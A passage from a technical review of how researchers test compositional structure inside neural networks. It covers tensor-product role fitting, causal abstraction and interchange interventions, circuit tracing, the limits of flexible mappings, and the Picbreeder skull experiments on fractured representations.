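| Fillers bound to roles | yes | yes | yes |

The researchers checked the last two rows on artificial encoders whose structure they knew. One used a tensor product with random vectors, and the other used a random vector for each pair. DISCOVER fitted both encoders well on familiar pairs, but it fitted only the tensor product encoder well on withheld pairs.

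The baseline for real networks is strict. Suppose three of the letter-position pairs in a list were withheld from the fit. If the fit gets the other letters right, it could still place the remaining three at random in the empty positions, and would be correct one time in 3! = 6. With n withheld pairs, the baseline is 1/n!.

A plain fit often failed this test, even on networks that later passed it. The researchers added a penalty that pushes the filler and role vectors to use as few entries as possible:

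mean squared error + λ · (Σₖ ‖Fₖ‖ + Σₖ ‖Rₖ‖)

where Fₖ lists the k-th entry of every filler vector, Rₖ does the same for roles, ‖·‖ is the length of the list, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With fewer entries in use, the words have to share them. On the withheld pairs used to choose λ, with five in each example, accuracy on the period vectors of three language models rose from 0% to between 86% and 90%. This is a legitimate way to choose between fits that do equally well on familiar pairs, and the final tests used different withheld pairs.

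In those tests, all seven language models were well above the baseline, except at the first layer in some cases. All the letter networks were too, except the standard transformer that interleaved lists, and GPT-OSS was on every task except arithmetic. When the researchers were choosing λ, the best accuracy with two withheld pairs was 43% for arithmetic (below the baseline of 50%), 94% for syllogisms, and 100% after rounding for the other tasks. McCoy and colleagues caution that noise could explain a failure, but these results don't show that GPT-OSS uses the same part to represent a 3 at the start of a sum and a 3 at the end.

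Most of these tests used a fixed sentence pattern, so a word withheld from a grammatical role was also withheld from the matching position. The results are good evidence that language models bind words to some kind of position, but they can't show that the position is grammatical. The evidence for grammatical roles comes from the edits to "popular", which can't rule out unstructured pairs, so no single experiment shows both that models bind words to positions and that those positions are grammatical.

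The pairs were missing only from the fit. GPT-OSS's training data probably included many descriptions of scientists doing things, so the test shows that the model represents familiar combinations systematically, but doesn't show that it can handle new ones. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may produce systematic vectors only for the combinations it includes, which would explain why networks with such vectors could still fail on benchmarks such as COGS.

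### How much the equation rules out

Once the roles are fixed, the equation is quite restrictive. With left-to-right roles, for instance, the vectors for four lists must satisfy

h(Q M Z) − h(Q S) + h(V S) = h(V M Z)

Most functions from lists to vectors don't have this property, and left-to-right roles failed on the networks that reversed lists. But people chose the roles in all these experiments, and they could build a lot of their own analysis into them. In arithmetic, for example, a number's role includes whether it is negative and which operators have appeared so far. Soulos and colleagues showed in 2020 that a version of DISCOVER can find roles by itself, but McCoy and colleagues preferred to state theirs in advance, to concentrate on how a network encodes structure rather than which structure it encodes.

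A richer role scheme can also fit a network that uses a simpler one. For example, bidirectional roles will fit any network that uses left-to-right roles, because the equation need not depend on the distance from the end. A good fit therefore means that the roles include the distinctions the network uses, but not that the network uses every distinction in the scheme. McCoy and colleagues say that finding the smallest scheme that works would require removing roles until the scheme no longer fits, which they have not done.

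Nor can a good fit tell the tensor product apart from its main rivals. Holographic reduced representations, which Tony Plate proposed in 1991, combine a filler and a role into a vector of the same length instead of a larger matrix. With two entries each, (a, b) and (c, d) become

(ac + bd, ad + bc)

Using the vectors from the start of this section, "dogs chase cats" becomes (0, 2) and "cats chase dogs" becomes (2, 0), so two numbers are enough to separate the sentences. However, "dogs as subject" and "cats as object" both become (0, 1), so these pairs can't be told apart. Longer vectors make such collisions less of a problem. Each entry is a sum of entries from the tensor product, so W can compute it. McCoy and colleagues note that the same is true of all the major schemes of this kind, so DISCOVER would fit a network that used any of them. They accept this because their hypothesis concerns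 what the schemes have in common, which is that a network multiplies fillers by roles and adds the results.

The lack of recursion is a more serious gap. Smolensky's formalism allows a filler to be a whole structure with its own fillers and roles, but these experiments use only simple fillers and a fixed list of roles. In sentences with two clauses, "subject of the first clause" and "subject of the second clause" are separate roles, and the equation doesn't require them to have anything in common. Separate roles solve the problem of "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally", but only by adding new roles for each clause.

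### Merging the tokens of a word or phrase

One might expect a model to form a vector for each phrase in a sentence, then use it to form the vector of any larger phrase that contains it. Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?*, looked for such vectors. At a chosen layer, they replaced the vectors of all the tokens in a word, or in a phrase identified by a parser, with a single vector, and let the model continue. If the model already treated the word or phrase as a unit, this should do little harm to its performance.

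They tested models with 124 million to 8 billion parameters on naming a word from its definition, finding a synonym and finding a more general term. They tested each model only on items it had originally got right. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost on definitions when the researchers merged the pieces of each word.

| Model | Merged vector | Near the first layer | A quarter of the way | Three quarters | Last layer |
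|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | average | 9.2 | 4.9 | 2.6 | 0.1 |
| Qwen-3B | average | 12.3 | 8.6 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Gemma-2B | average | 23.5 | 16.2 | 31.0 | 10.6 |
| Llama3-8B | average | 25.0 | 5.9 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Llama3-8B | last token | 100.0 | 94.6 | 60.4 | 8.4 |

Merging whole phrases caused sharp drops in accuracy on synonyms and more general terms. Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that the models compose meaning across many layers rather than at any particular one. They suggest that predicting the next token rewards a model for keeping tokens separate in early layers and combining them later. This explanation is possible, but the experiment measures lost accuracy, not how much information the tokens share.

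The losses are hard to interpret because merging also gives the later layers vectors and sequence lengths that may not have occurred in training. Such damage would be greatest when many layers remain and smallest at the end, which is roughly the pattern in most rows of the table. To rule this out, the researchers also merged tokens at random. A quarter of the way through a fine-tuned Llama3-3B, accuracy was 68.9% after merging the tokens of real words and 39.0% after merging random groups. They take the difference as proof that the losses reflect sensitivity to linguistic structure and not unfamiliar input, but it is better evidence that the pieces of a word already belong together more than random tokens do. When they kept the original length by repeating the merged vector, accuracy fell to 3.0%, which suggests that unfamiliar input can do a great deal of damage.

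The study is evidence against the idea that a phrase has one vector in one place, but it is compatible with the tensor product equation. In McCoy and colleagues' account of GPT-OSS, the role of an earlier word depends on which token's vector contains that word. Averaging the vectors for "popular" and "tutor" would mix roles that never occur together in a single vector, so even a network that fitted the equation perfectly could fail the merging test. According to both studies, information about structure is spread over several tokens.

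In 2022, Murty and colleagues introduced tree projections, an earlier method that looks for phrases without merging anything. It measures how much a phrase's representation changes when the model can no longer use the words outside the phrase. If a sentence divides into phrases that barely change, the model is processing it almost as a tree, building each phrase from its own parts. The method finds the tree that fits best and scores the fit. Transformers trained on three tasks became more tree-like during training, and the more tree-like ones generalised better to new combinations. The score measures how independent phrases are of the words around them, whereas DISCOVER describes what a vector contains, so a model could do well on one without the other. For example, if "doctor" is represented differently depending on whom the doctor helped, the phrase "the clever doctor" will score badly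 as a branch of a tree, even if every word in the sentence is bound to the right role.

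## Tracing how structure is computed and used

McCoy and colleagues' role equation describes what a model's vectors contain, but not how the model builds those vectors or uses them to produce an answer. Two networks could store the same words in the same roles but use them differently. To find out what a network does, researchers can write a small program that solves the task and test whether the network follows the same steps.

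### Matching a program to a network

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) call this causal abstraction analysis in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. The researcher first writes the hypothesis as a program with named intermediate variables, then looks for a part of the network that might store each variable. Finally, the researcher tests whether changing each part affects the network's output in the same way as changing the corresponding variable affects the program's output.

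Their introductory example is a network that adds three digits. A person might add the first two and then the third:

S = x + y
output = S + z

The hypothesis is that some location L in the network stores S. An interchange intervention tests it by inserting a value from one run into another:

1. Run the program on a base input, (1, 2, 3). Here S is 3 and the output is 6.
2. Run it on a source input, (4, 5, 6). Here S is 9 and the output is 15.
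3. Run it on the base input again, but set S to 9. The output is 9 + 3 = 12.
4. Run the network on (1, 2, 3), but replace the vector at L with the one the network computed there for (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the network also outputs 12.

If later layers ignored L, the output would stay at 6, and if L stored the complete sum, the output would be 15. But a network that adds y and z first, and stores that sum at L, would also output 12, because 1 + (5 + 6) = 12. The source input (4, 5, 9) distinguishes the two hypotheses, because the program still predicts 9 + 3 = 12, while the other network would output 1 + (5 + 9) = 15. One successful swap is therefore weak evidence that the network implements the program. A complete test covers every ordered pair of inputs, and with three digits, the 1,000 possible inputs form a million such pairs.

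The test also identifies information that a probe can read but the network doesn't use. In an example from the same paper, one layer contains three numbers, x + y, x + y + z and z, and the output copies only the middle one. A probe would find x + y in the first number, but replacing that number doesn't change the output.

The matched part can also be a direction in a vector instead of a whole vector or some of its entries. If w is a direction of length 1, the researcher replaces the base vector's component along w with the source's:

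h_new = h_base + (w · h_source − w · h_base) w

With w = (0.6, 0.8), h_base = (2, 1) and h_source = (−1, 2), the two dot products with w are 2 and 1, so h_new = (2, 1) − (0.6, 0.8) = (1.4, 0.2). This vector has the source's component along w and the base's component at right angles to w. One drawback is that the network may never compute (1.4, 0.2) for any real input.

Distributed alignment search finds such directions by keeping the network's weights fixed and learning a rotation of the vector space, so that swapping chosen coordinates has the effect the program predicts. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) applies the method to pronouns and defines the usual measure of success, interchange intervention accuracy, as the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the program's. Researchers calculate it on swaps they did not use to learn the rotation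 (*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, 2025).

The rotation can be essential. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a network that takes two pairs of objects as input and determines whether the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. The natural program compares the objects within each pair, then compares the two results. Researchers could not match the program's variables to sets of individual neurons, but they found a match after rotating a hidden layer's vectors.

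### An early test on BERT

Geiger, Lu and colleagues applied the method to natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Their sentences combined quantifiers, negation and modifiers, as in "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread", which contradict each other. A program labelled the examples by comparing matching phrases in the two sentences, from single words up to the full sentence.

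In the hardest version of the task, the training examples contained only the information a simple symbolic program would need to solve the rest. Accuracy on the test examples was 88% for BERT, 46% for the baseline, a recurrent network, and about 49% for a BERT-based model without pretraining.

To see whether BERT worked like the labelling program, Geiger and colleagues tested one intermediate variable at a time. In a simplified example, "some happy baker sings" contradicts "no baker sings", and "baker" covers everyone that "happy baker" covers. If we replace this relation with the opposite one, taken from a pair such as "happy person" and "happy baker", the program treats the second phrase as the narrower one. Its answer changes to "neither", because a happy person may sing without any baker singing. If BERT works the same way, its answer should also change when it receives the corresponding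 vector.

The researchers took 1,000 examples that the network had answered correctly and swapped vectors between all pairs of them at dozens of locations. They then looked for the largest set of examples in which every swap, in both directions, gave the predicted answer. For the relation between the object noun phrases, the best location in BERT was in the fourth layer, above the first sentence's object adjective. The set there contained 383 examples, compared with seven in the baseline's largest set. For the other variables, BERT's sets ranged from 5.5% to 21.4% of the examples, while none of the baseline's exceeded 2.5%.

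So BERT had some structure that the baseline lacked, but 383 is a generous estimate of how much. The researchers selected these examples because the swaps worked on them. They also required the program to predict a changed answer for only one pair in the set, so much of the agreement could come from swaps that should have made no difference. The result also barely distinguishes between some programs. When the variable wrongly included the first sentence's subject noun, the set still contained 372 examples. Testing one variable at a time also doesn't show that BERT uses the relations between small phrases to compute the relations between larger ones.

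Swaps were still much more selective than probes. Probes could read the noun-phrase relation at nearly every location considered, but swaps affected the answer as predicted at only a few of them.

### Composing a function, one head at a time

Interchange interventions can locate a variable without explaining how the network computes it. To explain the computation, researchers trace a circuit, a set of attention heads and other components that together produce a behaviour. *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (2023) found that, in a toy transformer trained to compose functions, attention selects the function and the feed-forward step applies it. Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025) traced a more complicated circuit from beginning to end in *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*.

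Their transformer has two layers that read a prompt and two that write the answer, with eight heads for each type of attention in a layer. Every prompt defines its own small code. A simplified one might contain:

- the question: B S A
- the colours: A = red, B = blue, D = pink
- an example of the function: A S D = pink red

The network has to work out from the example that S swaps its arguments, and answer "red blue". It was 98% accurate on 2,000 test prompts. Some of the individual definitions may have occurred in training, but not in the same combination.

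The circuit finds the answer as follows:

1. In "A = red", the symbol A attends to the A in the question and copies its position, which is third. In the same way, B picks up "first".
2. "Red" attends to the A beside it and copies "third", and "blue" copies "first" from B.
3. In "A S D = pink red", the token "pink" attends to D, the symbol for pink, and to S. Tang and colleagues propose that comparing the positions of D and S tells the network that D is third in "A S D". "Red" is labelled "first" by the same route.
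4. The part that writes the answer looks at the first colour after the equals sign, "pink", and copies its label, "third".
5. The output head looks for a colour whose label from the question is also "third". It finds "red" and writes it. For the next word, step 4 moves on to the second colour in the example, which has the label "first", and the output head finds "blue".

The network extracts "third, then first" from the example, and this works for any symbols and colours. The positions act as roles and the colours as fillers. Attention binds them by comparing the position in the output head's query with the positions in the colour tokens' keys.

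Tang and colleagues found the heads by working backwards from the answer and replacing the outputs of individual heads with their averages. Removing the heads for step 1 erased the position labels that step 2 should have passed on. In the most direct test, they swapped the positions of A and B where the first head reads them and changed nothing else. The output head's attention moved from "red" to "blue", as the account predicts. They did not show that the network's complete answer changes in the same way, since several heads do similar jobs and all of them would have to be edited together. They also note that tracing the circuit took a lot of manual work, which makes the approach hard to apply to large models.

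### Looking up variables

In Tang and colleagues' task, each colour is one step away from its symbol. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a transformer to follow longer chains. Given the lines "b = 8", "q = b" and "z = q", and a query about z, it should answer 8. The programs used in the study have 16 such lines before the query, including other chains as distractions, and the chain to follow can be up to four steps long. The model has 12 layers and 37.8 million parameters and trained on 450,000 programs.

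The model learned in three phases. For the first 800 training steps, it learned only that the answer is a digit, and was right about 12% of the time. Its accuracy then jumped to 56%, mainly because it guessed the number on the first line, or on the second line if that line had one. This works surprisingly often because long chains tend to start early in the program. Accuracy later jumped again and finally exceeded 99.9% for chains of every length.

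To trace the final mechanism, the researchers changed the number at the start of the chain, say from 8 to 3, and ran the model on both versions. They then copied one vector at a time from the run with 3 into the run with 8. If the answer changed to 3, that vector was carrying the number at that point.

In the example, the number starts at the "8" in the first line. It then appears at the "b" on the right of "q = b", at the "q" on the right of "z = q", at the "z" in the query, and finally at the colon where the model writes its answer. At each step, attention heads copy it from the line that defines a variable to a place that mentions the variable. One head in layer 6 does most of the copying in the first step, and three heads in layers 7 to 9 do most of it in the second and third. One of these three, in layer 8, takes part in both steps, so their mechanisms aren't entirely separate.

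The researchers also looked for separate components for variable names and values. They selected 26 directions that predicted the name and 10 that predicted the value, and swapped only these between programs. The swaps had the intended effect 87% of the time for names and 92% for values. This is good evidence of binding in a strict sense, since a researcher can change either the name or the value without changing the other.

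Two findings complicate this account. First, the model still uses the early shortcut. When the answer is on line 1, the model usually copies it straight to the end in an early layer, and the general mechanism overrides the shortcut only when the shortcut would give the wrong answer. A model can therefore have a systematic mechanism and not use it on a particular input. Second, Wu and colleagues could not trace the number past the second step in the four-step programs. The model answers these programs correctly, so it must use some route that their method of copying one vector at a time doesn't reveal.

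The test programs came from the same generator as the training programs, with the same 26 variable names and the same maximum chain length. There are too many possible programs for the model to have memorised them all, but the test doesn't show whether it could follow a chain of five. The traced mechanism uses later layers for later steps, so the number of layers limits how long a chain it can follow. A chain is closer to recursion than a board or a list is, because following it means repeating an operation on its own result, but it has no phrases inside other phrases.

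### Abstract variables in a large model

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for a comparable mechanism in Llama3-70B, a general-purpose model not trained for their task. They gave it prompts such as "fig lamp fig, oak pen oak, cup sky", where the correct continuation is "cup". This prompt follows the rule ABA, and others followed ABB. The words were random, so associations between particular words were no help. Llama was right 95% of the time.

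Yang and colleagues propose three stages:

1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads recognise that the third word in an example repeats an earlier word, and record which position it repeats. The word "fig" becomes, in effect, "A".
2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads look at the ends of the completed examples and predict that the next item is another "A".
3. In late layers, retrieval heads find the word that is "A" in the unfinished example, and the model outputs "cup".

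Their test of the first two stages is clever. Take these two prompts:

- fig lamp fig, oak pen oak, cup sky
- lamp fig fig, pen oak oak, sky cup

Both prompts have the answer "cup", but the first prompt repeats the first word of each group and the second prompt repeats the second word. If a head's output contains only the abstract variable, copying that output from the second run into the first should push the model towards "sky". Neither prompt has "sky" as its answer, so the effect can't come from copying the answer.

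A fairly small number of heads were influential, and they appeared in the expected order of layers. For the retrieval heads, the researchers used prompts that followed the same rule but had different answers. The attention patterns also fit the account. At the third word of an example, the symbol abstraction heads attended mostly to the first word under ABA and to the second under ABB.

A head's influence is how much the change raises the model's score for "sky" relative to its score for "cup". Suppose "cup" led by 6 points before the change and by 1 point afterwards. The head's influence would be 5, which is high, but the model would still answer "cup". A high influence therefore shows that a head pushes the answer in the predicted direction, but not that it controls the answer.

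When Yang and colleagues disabled the heads of any one type, starting with the most influential, the probability of the correct answer fell rapidly to zero. When they instead disabled the least influential heads in the same layers, they had to remove almost all of the model's heads for the same effect. But the least influential heads may do very little on any such prompt, which makes them a weak control. Disabling heads that are active in some other task would be a better control.

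The variables were not completely abstract either. The outputs of the first two types of head were similar mainly when they stood for the same variable, but they also retained some information about the particular word. Yang and colleagues conclude that Llama approximates symbol processing and suggest this might explain why language models reason better about some subjects than others.

A follow-up, *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), trained networks from scratch on a similar task. When the vocabulary was small and the rules were few, the networks first learned a solution based on simple statistics and developed symbolic mechanisms only after further training. Wu and colleagues' model developed in the same order, which suggests that a shortcut seen early in training is weak evidence of how the final network works.

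In the small networks, researchers knew the training data and could follow information almost all the way from the question to the answer. In Llama, Yang and colleagues identified the kinds of heads that matter for one task with two rules, but did not show that Llama uses the same heads to work out who did what to whom in an ordinary sentence. Wu and colleagues summarise other evidence of binding in large models. Davies and colleagues traced the retrieval of variable values in LLaMA-13B to nine attention heads and one feed-forward step. Feng and Steinhardt found vectors that link things to their attributes in every sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA model, and could transplant these vectors from one task to another. Transformers can learn such a mechanism completely, as the small networks did, and ordinary training produces at least parts of it in large models.

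### Can any network match any program?

A rotation makes it easier to find a program's variables in a network. A more complicated mathematical map makes it easier still, and with a complicated enough map the search can't fail. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that almost any network can be matched perfectly to any program for its task if the map can be arbitrarily complex. Their proof makes five assumptions:

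- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as texts can.
- Every layer's vectors retain all the information about the input.
- In every layer, some vector would lead to each possible output.
- The order of the program's steps can be fitted to the order of the layers.
- The network gives correct answers.

The adding network shows how such a map can make the test succeed for the wrong program. Suppose the network adds y and z first, but we test it against the program that adds x and y first, using the base input (1, 2, 3) and the source input (4, 5, 9). Because each vector retains the whole input, the map can translate it into two parts, the sum x + y and a code number that identifies the input. The swap then combines the source's sum, 9, with the code number for (1, 2, 3). No real input has that combination, so the map can translate it back into any vector, including one that makes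 the network output 12. The program predicted 12, so the test succeeds, although the map, not the network, added x and y.

Flexible probes have the same problem, which this method was supposed to avoid. Sutter and colleagues showed that it also occurs in practice. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". Their program has one variable, which records the order of the names. With a neural network as the map, they matched this program to Pythia language models with 100% accuracy, even when the models had random weights and couldn't do the task. For the task with two pairs of objects, their most complex map was over 80% accurate on an untrained network.

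Flexible maps also erased differences between layers. With a rotation, the match for the pairs task became much worse in the third layer, and this drop seemed to show where the network stored its comparisons. The more complex map matched all layers almost perfectly.

A program that first copies one of the objects matched the network only about half the time with every map tested. The paper attributes this to the maps' limited capacity, since the information seemed to be in the network. A perfect map may exist but be hard to learn. Still, the results on untrained networks show that a high score has no clear meaning by itself.

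### Simpler maps and new inputs

One reply is to allow only simple maps between a network and a program. Geiger and colleagues (2025) argue that whether a network implements a program always depends on which maps we accept. Most researchers accept only linear ones, such as rotations. A practical argument for this is that later parts of a network can easily use information stored linearly.

The results on Pythia give this some support. As the largest model learned to choose the right name, the accuracy of the linear match rose along with the model's own, and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. The most complex map was nearly perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to think the model stores the information linearly, but they can't justify the inference formally. The linear match was also sometimes more accurate than the model itself, so even a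 rotation may learn part of the task.

Restricting the search to linear maps could also miss real structure. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention small recurrent networks that store a sequence by giving each symbol a direction and recording its position by the size of the vector, so no rotation can separate the positions. They knew of no variable that a large pretrained language model stores nonlinearly, but this is weak evidence that none exists, since the studies they cite all looked for linear structure. Researchers can also mistake a linear representation for a nonlinear one until someone finds the right variables, as Li and colleagues did with the Othello board.

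The other reply is to test the map on inputs unlike those used to find it. When Sutter and colleagues trained their complex map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. The map had evidently learned something about the particular names instead of a general way to find their order. Their earlier perfect scores also came from new sentences, but those sentences contained familiar names, so a random split is as weak a test here as it was for SCAN.

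Linear maps need this test too. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) searched for the carry digit in two versions of a language model that wrote out its arithmetic. The search used a rotation learned from 1,024 pairs of four-digit problems and tested on 64 new pairs. The swap produced exactly the predicted answer in 1.6% of cases for one version and 12.5% for the other. These low scores show that the method can fail when the map is restricted. They don't prove that the models have no carry digit, since the search may have looked in the wrong place.

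The objection has less force against the studies of attention heads. Tang and colleagues and Yang and colleagues changed the heads' outputs directly, without a learned map that could itself produce the results. Yang and colleagues also chose the heads using one set of prompts and tested the effect of removing them on another. In both studies, though, people decide what each head is for, and a different description might fit the same results.

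The program can be too flexible as well. Suppose a network adds three digits correctly except for a few combinations. It implements a program with the same exceptions, and the simple rule matches it only approximately. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that the simple program may still be the better explanation, because it lets us say that the network sometimes misrepresents a sum, and because simpler programs may be better at predicting what the network will do next. We can check the prediction claim by testing a list of exceptions compiled from one set of inputs on another set. A set of examples chosen because the swaps worked on them, like the 383 in the BERT study, should also be tested on new inputs.

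## When behaviour and representation give different answers

A model can handle every new combination in a test even though nobody finds reusable parts inside it, or contain such parts and still fail the test. In their 2025 survey, Vegner and colleagues therefore separate behavioural systematicity, which is success on new combinations of familiar parts, from representational systematicity, which is a property of the internal structure that is supposed to explain this success. They compare this to the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between what speakers know and what they do on a given occasion.

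Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument was about representations. Vegner and colleagues find that the many benchmarks and models presented as answers to it mostly address behaviour.

### What the benchmarks measure

A benchmark measures a proxy for the property of interest. Vegner and colleagues judge how good these proxies are using Hadley's scale, which places quasi-systematicity between weak systematicity (handling familiar words in familiar positions) and strong systematicity (handling familiar words in new positions). A quasi-systematic learner can also handle a clause inside another clause, if it knows both structures from training and has seen each word of the inner clause in the same position in a simple sentence. For example, after learning "dogs chase cats" and "Ann knows that Bob sings", it can understand "Ann knows that dogs chase cats".

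Many datasets require less generalisation than their designers intended. When Lake and Baroni split SCAN at random and withheld 98% of the commands from training, each test command without a conjunction still occurred in the training data about eight times on average, evidently inside longer commands. One split of PCFG SET, a dataset of text-editing operations, tests pairs of operations that never occurred together in training. This split probably requires only weak systematicity, because each operation occurred in most positions during training. Another split trains networks on inputs with up to eight operations and tests them on inputs with nine or more, which requires at least quasi-systematicity.

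Picture datasets that recombine colours, shapes and positions also reach only the weak level, because they contain no nesting and no concept appears in a new kind of context. Lovering and Pavlick's pictures also reach only the weak level by that standard. Vegner and colleagues also cite Sun and colleagues, who found that the same methods rank differently on benchmarks meant to test the same ability.

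Above all, the survey recommends that researchers state which kind of systematicity they are claiming. A behavioural claim needs an argument that the task can't be solved with a weaker ability, and a representational claim needs evidence from inside the model. Vegner and colleagues also reject a definition on which a model behaves compositionally if it usually gets the whole right when it gets the parts right, whatever its training data contained. Without knowing the training data, we can't tell whether the model combined the parts or recalled the whole from training.

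Their interpretation of the internal evidence is more open to dispute. For example, they count Aljaafari and colleagues' merging experiment as evidence against systematic representations, but a network that binds fillers to roles could also fail that test.

### Four combinations of results

To combine the two kinds of evidence, we have to decide what counts as finding a representation. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) proposes four jointly sufficient conditions for an internal state to represent a feature. The state must carry information about the feature, the system must be able to exploit that information, doing so must enable robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state must play a causal part in that behaviour. A probe tests only the first condition, so testing the others requires interventions.

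Robust behaviour doesn't have to be successful. In one of Yetman's examples, a person who holds a map the wrong way round reliably gets lost, partly because of the map. A model could likewise have a representation and use it to produce wrong answers.

Vegner and colleagues discuss three situations, one of them being a test too flawed to support any conclusion. If the test is sound, there are four possible combinations:

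| New combinations | Compositional representation | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Model succeeds | Found | The model probably uses it, if changing it changes the answers as predicted |
| Model succeeds | Not found | The model is reliable on similar inputs, but how it succeeds is unknown |
| Model fails | Found | The model has the structure but doesn't use it correctly here |
| Model fails | Not found | The model may lack the structure, or both tests may have missed it |

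Even when a model succeeds at a task and researchers find the representation they were looking for, the model may also use other mechanisms. Wu and colleagues' transformer, for example, had both a general way to look up variables and a shortcut for answers on the first line. A strong intervention can hide such additional mechanisms, because the altered part may overwhelm others that normally contribute.

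When a model succeeds but a search of its representations finds no compositional structure, Fodor and Pylyshyn would infer that the structure exists anyway. Vegner and colleagues note that proving its absence would be a theoretical breakthrough, since it would answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, but a failed search doesn't prove absence. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. In a toy version, we add a secret number to each value, so 3 becomes 55 (with the secret 52) and 4 becomes 35 (with the secret 31). The computer adds 55 and 35 to get 90, and subtracting both secrets gives 7. Real schemes can carry out arbitrary computations this way. The example shows that behaviour can be systematic even when the intermediate values are designed to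 be unreadable. Lampinen and colleagues point out that such computation is generally too slow for practical use, so trained networks probably don't work like this.

Vegner and colleagues report that Kobayashi and colleagues found a transformer that failed despite having the relevant information. They trained it on a regression task with hidden variables that could combine in different ways. A probe could decode these variables from the transformer's vectors, but the transformer failed on combinations unlike those in training. It succeeded only after they added a second network that received the decoded variables as input. A behavioural test alone would have suggested that the transformer had never worked out the variables. Since the original transformer did not use them on the new combinations, the probe established only the first of Yetman's conditions for those cases.

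How much two negative results should count depends on how sensitive the tests are. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a model is equally likely to have the structure or lack it. If it has the structure, it passes the behavioural test 80% of the time and the internal search finds the structure 80% of the time. If it lacks the structure, it fails the behavioural test 80% of the time and the search finds nothing 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, the probability that a model with two negative results has the structure is

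0.2 · 0.2 / (0.2 · 0.2 + 0.8 · 0.9) = 5%

If the search finds an existing structure only 20% of the time, perhaps because the probe uses the wrong categories, the probability rises to 18%. The errors are also unlikely to be independent, since a weakly learned structure may be both hard to find and rarely used.

### One skull, two networks

No behavioural test can distinguish two networks that give the same output for every input. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two such networks. Each takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running a network on every pixel produces a picture that is a complete record of its behaviour.

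The first network draws a skull and came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked, while an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks that drew them. Kumar and colleagues converted this network into a standard layered design, replaced its weights with random ones and used ordinary gradient descent to train this second network to draw the same skull. The two networks' pictures look identical.

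The activity of each internal unit can also be drawn as a picture. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and separate units corresponded to features such as the eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained copy, the units formed an irregular patchwork, and left-right symmetry appeared only at the output. Kumar and colleagues call the evolved network's organisation a unified factored representation, because it encodes each regularity once and keeps independent features apart. They call the trained copy's organisation a fractured entangled representation, because it encodes the same regularity in several places and mixes features that should be independent.

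In the evolved network, changing one weight altered how far the mouth opened and changing another made the skull wink, whereas changing any single weight in the copy produced meaningless distortions. Kumar and colleagues consider it unlikely that the copy would look just as orderly if we examined directions in its vectors instead of single units. When they changed the weights in random directions, which doesn't depend on any choice of units, the evolved skull still varied sensibly while the copy's did not.

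The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of gradient descent, because the copy's layered design included connections that the evolved network didn't use. It also provides little evidence about language models, and Kumar and colleagues present the extension to them as a hypothesis. As a hint that language models have the same problem, they report that GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but answered 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time. Separate counting procedures for different objects would explain this, but so would a single procedure that sometimes receives a misread number. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and Kumar and colleagues concede that such behavioural signs are harder to find in newer models.

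### When training continues

In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) tested whether internal differences between networks that behave identically matter once training resumes. They trained the networks on one region of a picture, first towards an altered version, such as a skull with its mouth open, and then back to the original. After each of 30 cycles, they measured the error on the rest of the original picture.

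On four alterations that suited them, the evolved networks forgot much less than networks trained from scratch with the best settings the researchers could find. But when the alteration was an arbitrary X painted on one side of the skull, the evolved network forgot a lot too. So its good organisation protected it only against changes that fitted that organisation.

The four suitable alterations came from changing single weights in the evolved networks, which might have given those networks an unfair advantage. Lehman and Stanley therefore also used an image-editing model to create a smaller nose and a different open mouth. The evolved skull network still forgot less, although not every target they tried worked equally well. They also added spare units to the evolved networks without changing the pictures, and the more units they added, the more the networks forgot. The single weight that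 could produce the alteration was still there, so it alone is unlikely to explain why the original evolved networks forgot less.

However, low forgetting is not enough to show that a network encodes a regularity once. Lehman and Stanley's simplest function is |x|, which a network can compute as

k · [max(0, x) + max(0, −x)], with k = 1

Training on positive numbers can lower k to 0.25 and raise it again, which changes both sides together and then restores them. A second network computes a · max(0, x) + b · max(0, −x), with a = b = 1, and the same training changes only a. After a full cycle, neither network has forgotten anything, but only the first uses one rule for both sides. The measure of forgetting detects entanglement but can miss fracture. Checking the untrained side halfway through the cycle would distinguish the networks, because its coefficient would be 0.25 in the first and 1 in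 the second.

Even a network that encodes the symmetry once can lose it. Lehman and Stanley's hand-built network for |x| forgot when they changed the slope in one step, but resisted forgetting when they changed it in five or more small steps. Knowing how a network represents a rule is therefore not enough to predict what further training will do to it.

### Easy features take up more room

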